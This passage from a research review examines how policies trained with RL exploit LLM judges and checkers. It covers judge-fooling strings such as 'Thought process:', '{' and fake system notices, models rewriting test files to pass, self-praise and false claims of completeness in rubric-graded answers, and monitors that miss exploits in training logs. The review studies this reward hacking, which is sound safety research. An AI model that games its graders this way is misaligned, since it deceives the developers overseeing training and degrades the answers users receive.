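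Li and colleagues also appended the strings to wrong answers, each written as a sentence such as "Therefore, 31." The table compares the two tests' averages over the four sets of questions. A question again counts if any string works.

| Judge | String as the whole answer | String after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23% |
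| Gemma-3-4B | nearly 100% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 3.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 6% | 0% |

The judges accepted the wrong answers at most 2% of the time when no string followed them. For some judges, the test with appended strings used fewer strings, which may explain part of the drop.

The appended test is much closer to the case of planted text, such as the sentence about checking. Most judges that accept an opener on its own apparently reject it after a visible mistake. But Li and colleagues searched for strings that work as a complete answer, so an outsider who searched for phrases that work after a wrong answer might find better ones.

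### Twenty runs with an ordinary judge and twenty with a hardened one

Neither test shows whether a policy would find these weaknesses on its own. Li and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO without giving it any of the strings. Each run had 500 steps of 16 responses, 8,000 in total, with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

They ran the same experiment with a *hardened* copy of the judge, made by fine-tuning Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers labeled yes. The other half were labeled no and contained discovered strings, wrong answers, or strings inside plausible solutions. On strings discovered with other families of models, hardening reduced the judge's false-positive rate from 98.3% to 0.4%.

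Each judge had ten runs on MATH and ten on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses. The table also shows how many runs ended with responses averaging fewer than 30 words.

| | MATH, ordinary judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, ordinary judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
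| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Runs ending under 30 words | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct responses | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

Hardening the judge clearly reduced the number of wrong responses that earned a reward. Its effect on the policy's writing is less clear, because a false positive requires both a bad response and a judge that accepts it. The count would fall even if the policy kept writing the same empty responses, as long as the hardened judge rejected them.

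Response length is a more direct measure of the policy's behavior. On MATH the difference is five of ten runs versus two of ten, which could easily be chance, and on GSM8K there is no difference. The share of correct responses did rise on both sets, but Li and colleagues measured it only roughly, by looking for the reference answer in the text.

In one MATH run with the ordinary judge, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps. By step 167 it was repeating fragments such as "AuthProvider", and by step 170 it was writing nothing.

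Empty responses were the main exploit, making up 11,594 of the 13,190 false positives (88%) across the 20 runs with the ordinary judge. One GSM8K run contributed 5,629 of the total, so the percentage mostly reflects a few badly collapsed runs.

The search could not have found this exploit, because every string it produced had at least one token. Li and colleagues argue that the policy converged on the weaknesses their search had revealed, and some responses support this. The policy wrote 33 responses full of "Assistant" headers on MATH and more than 200 resembling "You are a helpful assistant" on GSM8K. But these make up only about 2% of the false positives, and the policy mostly learned something simpler than any string in the pool.

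Hardening the judge also worked against empty responses, although the researchers had not designed it for that. With the hardened judge, only 74 empty responses passed in 20 runs.

But the judge's approval cannot fully explain why policies stopped producing text. One GSM8K run with the hardened judge ended with responses averaging zero words, even though the judge had wrongly accepted only 68 of the run's 8,000 responses. Training such a small model this way may be unstable even when the judge has no weakness to exploit.

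### Weaknesses that policies did not find

Li and colleagues also trained a stronger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, against the ordinary Qwen3-30B judge on MATH. Three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse. The larger model solved more problems and relied less on the judge's mistakes. Three runs are too few to establish how policy size affects the risk, however. Zhao and colleagues' policy, which collapsed completely, also had 7 billion parameters.

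Omni-Judge showed the clearest mismatch between a judge's weakness and a policy's behavior. It was the most vulnerable judge in the appended test, mainly to the special markers that separate turns in a chat. But when Li and colleagues used it to train the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the policy did not collapse, even without hardening. The policy never wrote the markers, and Omni-Judge rejected the policy's empty and garbled responses.

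The opposite happened with General-Verifier. The discovered strings had fooled it on less than 4% of questions in every test set, yet all five policies trained against it collapsed. It wrongly accepted about half of their responses. When a response broke off before giving an answer, the verifier filled in the answer while reasoning and then accepted the response.

Other tests had shown more clearly that this verifier could be fooled. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems, while Li and colleagues report that hand-picked strings from that earlier work almost never fooled it. The two teams may have extracted its verdicts differently, since Li and colleagues' method relies on the first word of the output and this verifier outputs its reasoning before its verdict. A low false-positive rate may therefore mean only that the test missed the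 weakness.

A judge's weakness alone doesn't predict what a policy will learn, because the favored text must also appear during training and receive a higher reward than the alternatives.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with weaknesses they controlled exactly. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, using a program that accepted correct results but also any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it before mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy leveled off lower than it did with a flawless checker. When the word was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

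The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start of training and tended to accompany wrong answers caused collapse. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers faded, although the checker would have rewarded every use. Some rare phrases that accompanied correct answers spread, because learning to solve the problems also made those phrases more common.

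When Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed checker with a flawless one, accuracy often recovered, but in most cases the policy kept the favored word or phrase and combined it with correct reasoning.

A policy may also learn to fool the judge without a special phrase. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school arithmetic against judges that saw no reference answer. When the judge was Qwen2.5-3B, the share of the smaller policy's answers that it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with mistakes, such as one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

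Another judge in that study, Qwen3-0.6B, accepted 97% of wrong answers cut off by the length limit. Wang found no sign that the policy had learned to exploit this with meaningless text, and the wrong answers the judge accepted were about as long as the others. Before reinforcement learning, Wang had fine-tuned the policies on 2,000 worked solutions, which may have made responses without content too rare to be rewarded. Lyu and colleagues account for such cases by calculating a string's exposure from how often the policy writes it and how often the judge accepts it.

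## Which judge-favored phrase will a policy adopt under reinforcement learning?

The first phrase to spread is usually the one rewarded most often at the start of training. How often a phrase is rewarded depends as much on how often the policy writes it as on how often the judge accepts it. A different phrase can become more common later. On problems that the policy already solves most of the time, a phrase may not spread even if it regularly fools the judge.

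### An experiment with planted strings

Lyu and colleagues ran the closest test of planting. They put 14 judge-fooling strings into a policy's fine-tuning data before training the policy with GRPO. Thirteen came from tests by Huang and colleagues, and the other was "Thought process:", one of the master keys. Some strings are nearly empty, such as "{", the word "True" or a run of random characters. Many are claims that the answer is correct, sometimes written in French, in full-width letters or inside web-page code. Others are instructions to the grader, such as a fake system notice that every check must return yes.

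Before training, they measured how often each of seven judges accepted each string on 471 math problems. They tested each exact string because its acceptance rate could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for strings of its kind. For example, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "{" on 69% of the problems, but Huang and colleagues had found that it accepted only 8.3% of a mixed set of empty symbols.

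The judge's prompt also matters. In this experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was given the reference answer and the response but not the question, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems. When Zhao and colleagues included the question, it accepted the same string on 24% of MATH problems. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B, leaving out the question lowered the acceptance rate instead. A false-positive rate is therefore specific to a judge and its prompt, and Lyu and colleagues used the same prompt for testing and training.

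The researchers fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of them with the strings. Each string took up 6, 24 or 80 of the examples (0.3%, 1.2% or 4%). They made three versions of the policy and rotated these doses among the strings, so that every string had each dose once. Otherwise, the strings the policy wrote most often might also have been the ones the judges liked best, and the researchers couldn't have separated the two influences.

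The researchers did 24 GRPO runs, one for each combination of four judges, three versions of the policy and two sets of problems (hard and easy). They did nine more runs on hard problems with three judges they had held back to check their predictions, and three control runs with a policy without planted strings, for a total of 36 runs. Each run had 300 steps of 256 responses, eight to each of 32 problems. The judge's yes or no was the only reward.

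Lyu and colleagues regularly sampled 200 answers to test problems. They counted a string as adopted once, at two checks in a row, the share of answers that consisted mainly of the string and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points.

### Counting rewards per step

Reinforcement learning rewards a string only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the string's propensity by its false-positive rate to get its *exposure*. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per step gives the string's expected number of rewards per step at the start of training.

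Suppose the policy answers with a certain string 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The string's exposure is 1.2%, so it earns about 3 rewards in each step of 256 responses. In the main runs, strings had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time the policy adopted them. At that rate, adoption would take about 75 to 260 steps.

In practice it takes less time, because each reward makes the string a little more common. The first strings to spread had collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate. If x is the initial number of rewards per step, a curve fitted to these cases puts adoption at step

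281 / x^1.03.

For the string in the example, that is about step 90.

A dose of 0.3% was too small for a string to spread during the run. If a policy writes a string 0.3% of the time, the string receives at most 0.77 rewards per step, even if the judge always accepts it. At that rate, the formula predicts adoption at about step 370, after the run has ended. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, no string spread when planted at 0.3%. At 1.2%, 2 of 112 combinations of string and run ended in adoption, and at 4%, 7 of 112 did. A longer run might have given the rarest strings time to spread, though planted strings tended to fade unless the judge accepted them.

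The policy adopted at least one string in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted strings with hard problems. In all 12, it first adopted the string with the highest exposure. That string also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs, and it was the string the policy initially wrote most often in 2. In 5 runs, neither was true.

The false-positive rate alone still separates dangerous strings from harmless ones quite well. In about 94% of comparisons across the 24 main-judge runs, the adopted string had a higher false-positive rate than the one that did not spread. Adding exposure as a predictor raised that to 97%. The false-positive rate is much worse at predicting which of several dangerous strings a policy will adopt.

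The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned policies.

### Two strings with opposite strengths

A developer would probably notice the large share of planted strings in the main runs, so Lyu and colleagues planted only two strings in each of the six smaller runs. Together, the two strings were planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, the policy wrote one string more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

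| Judge | Planted string and share | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Rewards per step | Adopted at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim about "advanced algorithms", 2% | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer, 1% | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{", 2% | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:", 1% | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
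| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer, 1.8% | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice, 2% | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

In all six runs, the policy first adopted the string with the higher exposure, as the researchers had predicted before training. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong string for the first two pairs, and propensity alone would have predicted the wrong one for the last pair.

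Adoption came at steps 40 to 60, earlier than the predicted 59 to 84 but within the margin of error the researchers had set beforehand. The winning strings had gained rewards unusually fast, perhaps because there were fewer competing strings than in the main runs.

Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose clear-cut cases. They trained a policy only if the leading string's exposure was at least 1.3 times the runner-up's, and they dropped one planned pair because chance variation in the measured rates could have reversed the prediction.

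### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

No string spread in the 12 runs on easy problems, although some should have earned as many as 9.4 rewards per step. The way GRPO turns rewards into advantages explains this.

Let q be the share of the eight responses in a group that the judge accepts. Rewards are 1 or 0, so their average is q. Their standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7) if the calculation divides by 7 instead of 8, as is usual for a sample. The advantage of an accepted response is then

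(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

For a rejected response, the same steps give −√(7q/(8(1 − q))).

Problems counted as hard if the policy had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. The table uses a typical acceptance rate for each difficulty and a string that the judge accepts 60% of the time.

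| | Hard problems (q = 20%) | Easy problems (q = 64%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage when the judge accepts | +1.87 | +0.70 |
| Advantage when the judge rejects | −0.47 | −1.25 |
| Average for the string | +0.94 | −0.08 |

On hard problems, the string earns a reward much more often than the policy's honest attempts, so training makes it more common. On easy problems, it earns a reward slightly less often than honest attempts, so training makes it less common even though it is rewarded 60% of the time. In general, a string becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response.

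Lyu and colleagues turned this into a refined score, the string's propensity multiplied by its average advantage. It also ranked every winner first in the main and two-string runs, and it better predicted that the strings on easy problems would not spread. The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the planted strings on both the hard and easy sets early in training. The two sets came from partly different sources, but the gap in acceptance of ordinary responses remained when the researchers looked at one source alone.

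Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found a similar threshold in *Wrong the Same Way* using a different approach. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in one version and the same for all 64 in another, but the checker's error rate was identical. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of rewarded responses. Afterward, they made up 2.5% when the accepted wrong answers differed and 16% when they were the same.

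The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. When a wrong answer earns reward on one problem, it becomes more likely on the others too, and when it fails to earn reward on those, it becomes less likely on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared. In a simplified version of their analysis, a wrong answer spreads if the share of problems on which it earns reward, weighted by how often the model gives it on each problem, exceeds the model's overall pass rate.

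The rise to 16% is uncertain because the median run ended at 11%. Larger learning rates could also make even the narrowly accepted answers spread. But the widely accepted answer did better than the narrowly accepted ones at every learning rate where training was stable. A fixed planted phrase that fools a judge on most problems would count as widely accepted.

The pass rate usually rises during training, so a phrase that spreads early can become less common later. If the judge accepts it on 30% of problems, it can spread while the policy passes 20% of the time and decline once the policy passes 40%.

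### When a second string takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts which string spreads first, not which one the policy ends up with. In four of the six two-string runs, the string that spread first had the lower false-positive rate. In three of those four, the policy later adopted the other string too, and by step 300 that string had replaced the first.

Once "{" fills most groups, the average acceptance rate approaches 69%, the judge's rate for "{", so the average advantage of "{" is close to zero. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time, now has an average advantage of about +0.34 and starts to spread. It can spread only if the policy still writes it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing the claim about theorems before that claim could spread, and the claim about "advanced algorithms" remained dominant.

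An auditor checking a judge before a short run should therefore look mainly at exposure. In a long run, any string that the judge accepts very often and the policy still writes occasionally could become the successor, even if it would spread slowly on its own.

A developer who finds a dangerous string might block it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of their runs with a rule that rejected one string. In two of them, they blocked the judge's favorite string, which the policy had not adopted in the original run, and the policy adopted the same string as before. In the other two, they blocked the string the policy had originally adopted, and a different one spread only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

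Exposure correctly predicted which phrase the policy would adopt in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. In the remaining run, exposure predicted that the policy would adopt the fake system notice, but the notice did not spread. The judge accepted it on 30% of problems, barely above the 26% acceptance rate for ordinary responses.

### Accurate judges can be easier to exploit

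Developers usually compare judges by how accurately they grade ordinary answers. For the four main judges, that measure would have been a poor guide.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Hard-problem runs with an adopted string |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 98.5% | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 96.7% | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 1 of 3 |

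The second judge is the fine-tuned version of the fourth. In the earlier runs by Huang and colleagues, a policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. On answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But it also made the judge easier to fool with claims of authority, such as a sentence crediting advanced algorithms. The judge accepted such claims 35% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning.

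The planted-string runs used the same three starting policies with both judges, so only the judges' acceptance rates differed. Across all the main runs, no string that started below 1.92 rewards per step spread. With the original judge, a string started at or above that level in one of the three policies, and only that policy learned to exploit it.

This explains the planted runs but only partly explains the original ones. Nobody had planted "{" in the policy that Huang and colleagues trained, and they did not report how often the policy wrote the symbol before training.

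They recommend judges like xVerify, which give a verdict immediately, over judges that reason first. They argue that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to steer the judge. Their own data suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B, which was not trained as a verifier, accepted at most 1.3% of the strings in six broad categories. The math-specialized model of the same size accepted 37.8% of bare claims that the answer could be proved.

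Newer judges vary just as much. Of the two 2026 models that Lyu and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2% and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4% and no other string. Even with the highest propensities in the experiment, these strings would have earned less than 0.17 rewards per step from Qwen3.8, so the researchers did not train a policy against it. Its resistance to strings collected in 2025 is encouraging, but a policy might still find an untested string that it accepts.

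Qwen3.6, one of the three judges held back for checking, accepted only one string often. In one version of the policy, that string had the 0.3% dose, and Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that no string would spread in that run.

### A small share of cheating in the fine-tuning data

An exploit may get into fine-tuning data without an outsider putting it there. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle that required combining numbers to reach a target. A test program, not an AI judge, checked the solution and supplied the reward. The models could edit both the puzzle file and the test program, and rewriting the test to accept everything worked every time.

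When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, having kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of those were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted.

After fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever cheated. Reinforcement learning brought the cheating back within 100 steps, and it peaked at 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same preparation. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, it also stayed near zero and solved more puzzles than under any other countermeasure they tried.

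The fine-tuning data may also have determined how the policy cheated. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's cheats disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, which could explain the difference, but the result fits the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies the particular exploit it finds in the policy.

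Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in sets of 2,000 examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, shares of 5%, 10% and 20% all led to cheating in roughly 80% of responses, and a higher share only made it start sooner. In Qwen2.5-3B, cheating leveled off at about 19% of responses with a 5% share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the higher shares. A simple count of rewards would explain why cheating started sooner with higher shares, but not why it leveled off at a lower rate in Qwen2.5-3B with the 5% share.

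### Comparing one training run with another

Exposure works best for comparing strings within a single run, where everything else is equal. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which models learned programming tasks with built-in loopholes, and noted when at least half of the responses exploited a loophole. Policies that cheated more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner.

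How soon cheating took over depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem, and it also varied between runs with identical settings. Cheating took over sooner when problems went from easy to hard and when the policy wrote more responses to each. Larger groups of responses plausibly have this effect because they are more likely to contain a rare exploit. If a policy uses an exploit in 1% of its responses, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. A lone success also has a larger advantage in a larger group, about 7.9 among 64 responses compared with 3.75 among 16.

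The level of 1.92 rewards per step comes from one training setup and would probably shift with the group size, learning rate or run length, so it is not a general safety limit.

### Phrases that spread alongside good answers

A phrase can also spread without fooling the judge at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For a phrase that is either present or absent, it reduces to

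change in frequency = p × (w − 1).

Here p is the share of responses with the phrase, and w is the average factor by which an update multiplies the probability of those responses. If p is zero, it stays zero, however highly the judge would score the phrase. If p is above zero, the phrase becomes more common whenever w exceeds 1, whether the reward is for the phrase itself or for the good answers it appears in.

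In one experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions after seeing another person's suggestion. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

The phrases that Egashira and colleagues built into a flawed checker all had a false-positive rate of 100%, so exposure would rank them by frequency alone. That could not explain why some rare phrases spread while others faded. The researchers explained the difference by calculating the average advantage that responses with each phrase would have had under a flawless checker. Rare phrases could spread when this average was positive.

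Lyu and colleagues could ignore this influence because their strings replaced the whole answer. When a phrase appears inside an otherwise normal answer, exposure only partly predicts whether the policy will adopt it.

### From whole answers to a closing sentence

The sentence "This answer has been checked step by step" could not have spread in the main experiment. When a response contained a final answer in a box, the judge received only the contents of the box, so a sentence after the box could not affect the verdict.

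A judge that reads the whole response could reward the sentence, but the gain per use would probably be small. Suppose the policy writes the sentence in 2% of its responses, and half of those responses are wrong. If the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers with the sentence and 20% without it, the sentence adds about 0.25 rewards per step of 256 responses. The string in the first example, which replaced the whole answer, added twelve times as much.

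The evidence is also narrow in scope. The experiment used one small policy and whole-number answers, and it introduced the strings only through fine-tuning. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce what triggers them than on how often they occur. But 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and Llama-3.1-8B's resistance in the puzzle experiment shows that model families can differ.

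A policy trained against a judge that sees no reference answer may not adopt a fixed phrase. In Wang's experiments, the fluent wrong solutions had no single string whose exposure anyone could have measured in advance. The share of wrong answers accepted still depended on the judge. After 100 to 150 steps against Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes, the smallest judge's acceptance rate for the smaller policy's wrong answers had risen from 45% to 99%, the middle one's from 27% to 86%, and the largest one's from 16% to 47%.

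## Do policies also pick up favored styles and stock phrases in open-ended tasks?

Policies often do pick up favored styles and stock phrases. When researchers gave a judge a fixed preference for certain words, closings, formats or self-praise, the policy learned to exploit it in six of eight settings. Policies have also learned needless affirmations and false claims of completeness from unaltered judges. These habits appear inside otherwise normal answers, as planted text usually would.

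In open-ended tasks such as health advice, the judge often scores a response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that prompt. For a question about a rash, the criteria might include listing warning signs and saying when to see a doctor. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A phrase that sways the judge can raise the score of a good answer as well as a bad one.

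### A judge with a known preference

Wang and colleagues call their setup CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. Two judges, both Qwen3.5-27B, grade each response. One scores it from 0 to 1 against the rubric, and the other checks only for the favored feature and adds 0.5 if that feature is present. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains with GRPO on the sum of the two scores. The researchers record each score separately, so they can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

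They trained on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. To find when exploitation began, they tracked the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses that had the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often. At that step, about a fifth of all responses earned the bonus.

The odds ratio in the table compares how often responses with and without the feature succeed at the real task.

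| Dataset | Favored feature | Exploitation starts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm or reassuring closing | step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Closing with "feel free" | step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 |
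| VerInstruct | Warm or reassuring closing | never | not reported |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | never | not reported |

The self-praise runs most closely resemble the case where an outsider plants the sentence "This answer has been checked step by step". In both runs, the policy learned to add a note about how well its answer met the request. But the judge rewarded any wording of that kind, whereas the outsider's sentence would have to spread word for word.

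### Why some features took hold hundreds of steps earlier

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often a feature accompanies real success. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with the feature divided by the odds without it. They counted a response as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5, and used only the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. If 40% of responses without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means 26% of responses with self-praise do.

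A feature that accompanies good answers can spread even without a bonus. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on quality, but a trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. In CHERRL, most of the favored features started with a slight negative correlation with quality, which the bonus had to overcome.

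Within each dataset, features with higher odds ratios took hold earlier. But that pattern is based on three runs per dataset, and it fails when Wang and colleagues compare the two datasets at other bonus sizes. With a bonus of 0.3, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than "feel free" (0.88 compared with 0.79) but took hold 183 steps later. With a bonus of 1.0, its ratio was again higher, but it took hold 192 steps later.

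The size of the bonus also makes it unlikely that the odds ratio is the whole explanation. In the example with success rates of 40% and 26%, self-praise would lower the average score by 0.14 points even if every failure lost a full point, so the 0.5 bonus would still leave self-praising answers 0.36 points ahead. A feature with an advantage that large should spread quickly once the policy writes it regularly, so a delay of more than 450 steps suggests that the policy rarely wrote it at first. The odds ratio does not measure this starting frequency, which is half of what Lyu and colleagues call exposure.

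The researchers attribute the two runs without exploitation to the features' rarity and suspect that longer training would have uncovered both features. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that more training always helps. Its small models learned puzzles from recorded games and were then trained with reinforcement learning. When the games rarely showed a player switching to another action after a failure, the models did not discover switching during reinforcement learning and did it even less often.

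The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a policy picks up a behavior. According to the formula, each batch shifts the policy toward the behavior in proportion to the behavior's current frequency multiplied by its average advantage. If the advantage stays the same, a behavior that starts at 0.1% needs about ten times as long to take off as one that starts at 1%. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their planted strings has almost the same shape. A related formula in the report predicts how much each part of the reward will rise during training. With its constant fitted on a single run, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

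The formula also fits the sudden starts in CHERRL. The phrase "feel free" took 93 steps to appear in 20% of the top-scoring responses and only 18 more to appear in 60%.

### The size of the bonus and the difficulty of the feature

Exploitation began earlier with a larger bonus, but by less than the bonus's size would suggest. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, "feel free" took hold at step 70 instead of 133, and the three-part format at step 262 instead of 316. This is probably partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the difference between small and large bonuses.

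Once a feature was established, the bonus mattered even less. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses at every bonus size. In the other five exploited settings, the features spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps.

The format may have spread slowly because it is hard to write. Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to produce each feature 300 times. It produced the chosen words every time, the warm closings in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. By this measure, a short planted sentence would be among the easiest features to spread.

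The test measures whether the policy can write a feature when asked, not whether it tends to. Qwen3-4B could praise itself almost whenever asked, yet self-praise was the last feature it picked up in both datasets. An outsider could make the policy pick it up sooner by adding self-praise to the fine-tuning data.

### What happens to the answers

The table compares the trained policies on a benchmark close to their training task. IFBench tests instruction following, so it applies to the policies trained on VerInstruct.

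| Policy | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | no exploitation |
| Bonus for warm closings | no exploitation | 43.2 |

Every policy that exploited the bonus did worse than the one trained without it. The drop was largest for self-praise, which left both policies well below their starting level. A friendly closing did less harm, and on HealthBench that policy still improved slightly on the original model. The favored text could do damage without replacing the answer, because the policy also lost some of the training that would have improved its answers.

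A general benchmark could hide the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator shares some of the preferences they built into the judge.

The study also tested whether a developer could spot the exploits from training logs without knowing the judge's preference. A monitor that read three responses at each of 16 checkpoints, one checkpoint at a time, flagged none of the three HealthBench runs that contained exploits. An offer such as "feel free to ask" looks normal in a single medical answer. An AI agent that could search the logs and compare early responses with late ones detected all six exploits, and its estimates of when they began were off by an average of 20 steps. Each search cost about five cents. The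 comparison included only runs with an exploit, so it can't measure the false-alarm rate.

### Habits that nobody built into the judge

Researchers saw a stock phrase spread under AI feedback as early as 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a policy with a reward model trained on AI harmlessness labels. Overtrained policies answered most of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

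More recent cases come from rubric-based training. Wang and colleagues list several projects, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), that reported length bias, self-praise, a flattering tone or other ways of exploiting the judge.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a pattern very similar to the invented sentence about checking. During rubric-based training, a policy's responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts. The rubric then provided no training signal on those prompts, because GRPO relies on score differences within a group. The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and had another model regrade the responses, with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone.

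This case shows that a judge can reinforce claims of correctness in ordinary training, without an artificial bonus. But the policy could word the claims in any way, so the case does not show that one particular sentence would come to dominate.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a policy to predict the next line of everyday conversations. The policy and the judge were both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The judge compared the policy's line with the one a person had written, and scored how closely the meanings matched and how much of the person's information the policy included. Although the judge could see the person's line, the policy learned to write long, over-accommodating replies full of needless affirmations and side details.

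After 1,000 training steps, the policy that reasoned before replying scored about 1.8 out of 2, and the one that replied immediately scored about 1.4. But in a blind test with 100 samples, neither won any comparisons with the human-written line. The untrained model won 36.5% of its comparisons, and a model fine-tuned directly on human replies won 47.25%. Gandhi and colleagues tried different rubrics, but the policies usually still ended up exploiting the judge.

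The completeness score may have encouraged the padding, because a longer reply is more likely to include whatever the human line contained, and the score doesn't penalize the extra text. The affirmations are harder to explain this way. Nobody counted them, so their share of the change is unknown.

### When the rubric itself rewards the wrong style

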